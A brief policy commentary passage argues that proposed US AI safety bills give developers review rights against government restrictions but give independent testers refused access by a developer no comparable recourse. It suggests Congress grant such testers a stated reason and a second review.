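The bills do more to ensure fairness for developers than for their customers. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise oversight with "due process" in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act included administrative review and limited court review of emergency restrictions, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter. A developer could use that review if the government blocked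 its model, but a tester could not use it if the developer refused her access. Congress could give refused testers the right to a reason and to a second review by someone who was not involved in the original decision. The developer would still set most of the criteria, but it would no longer be the only judge of whether it had followed them.
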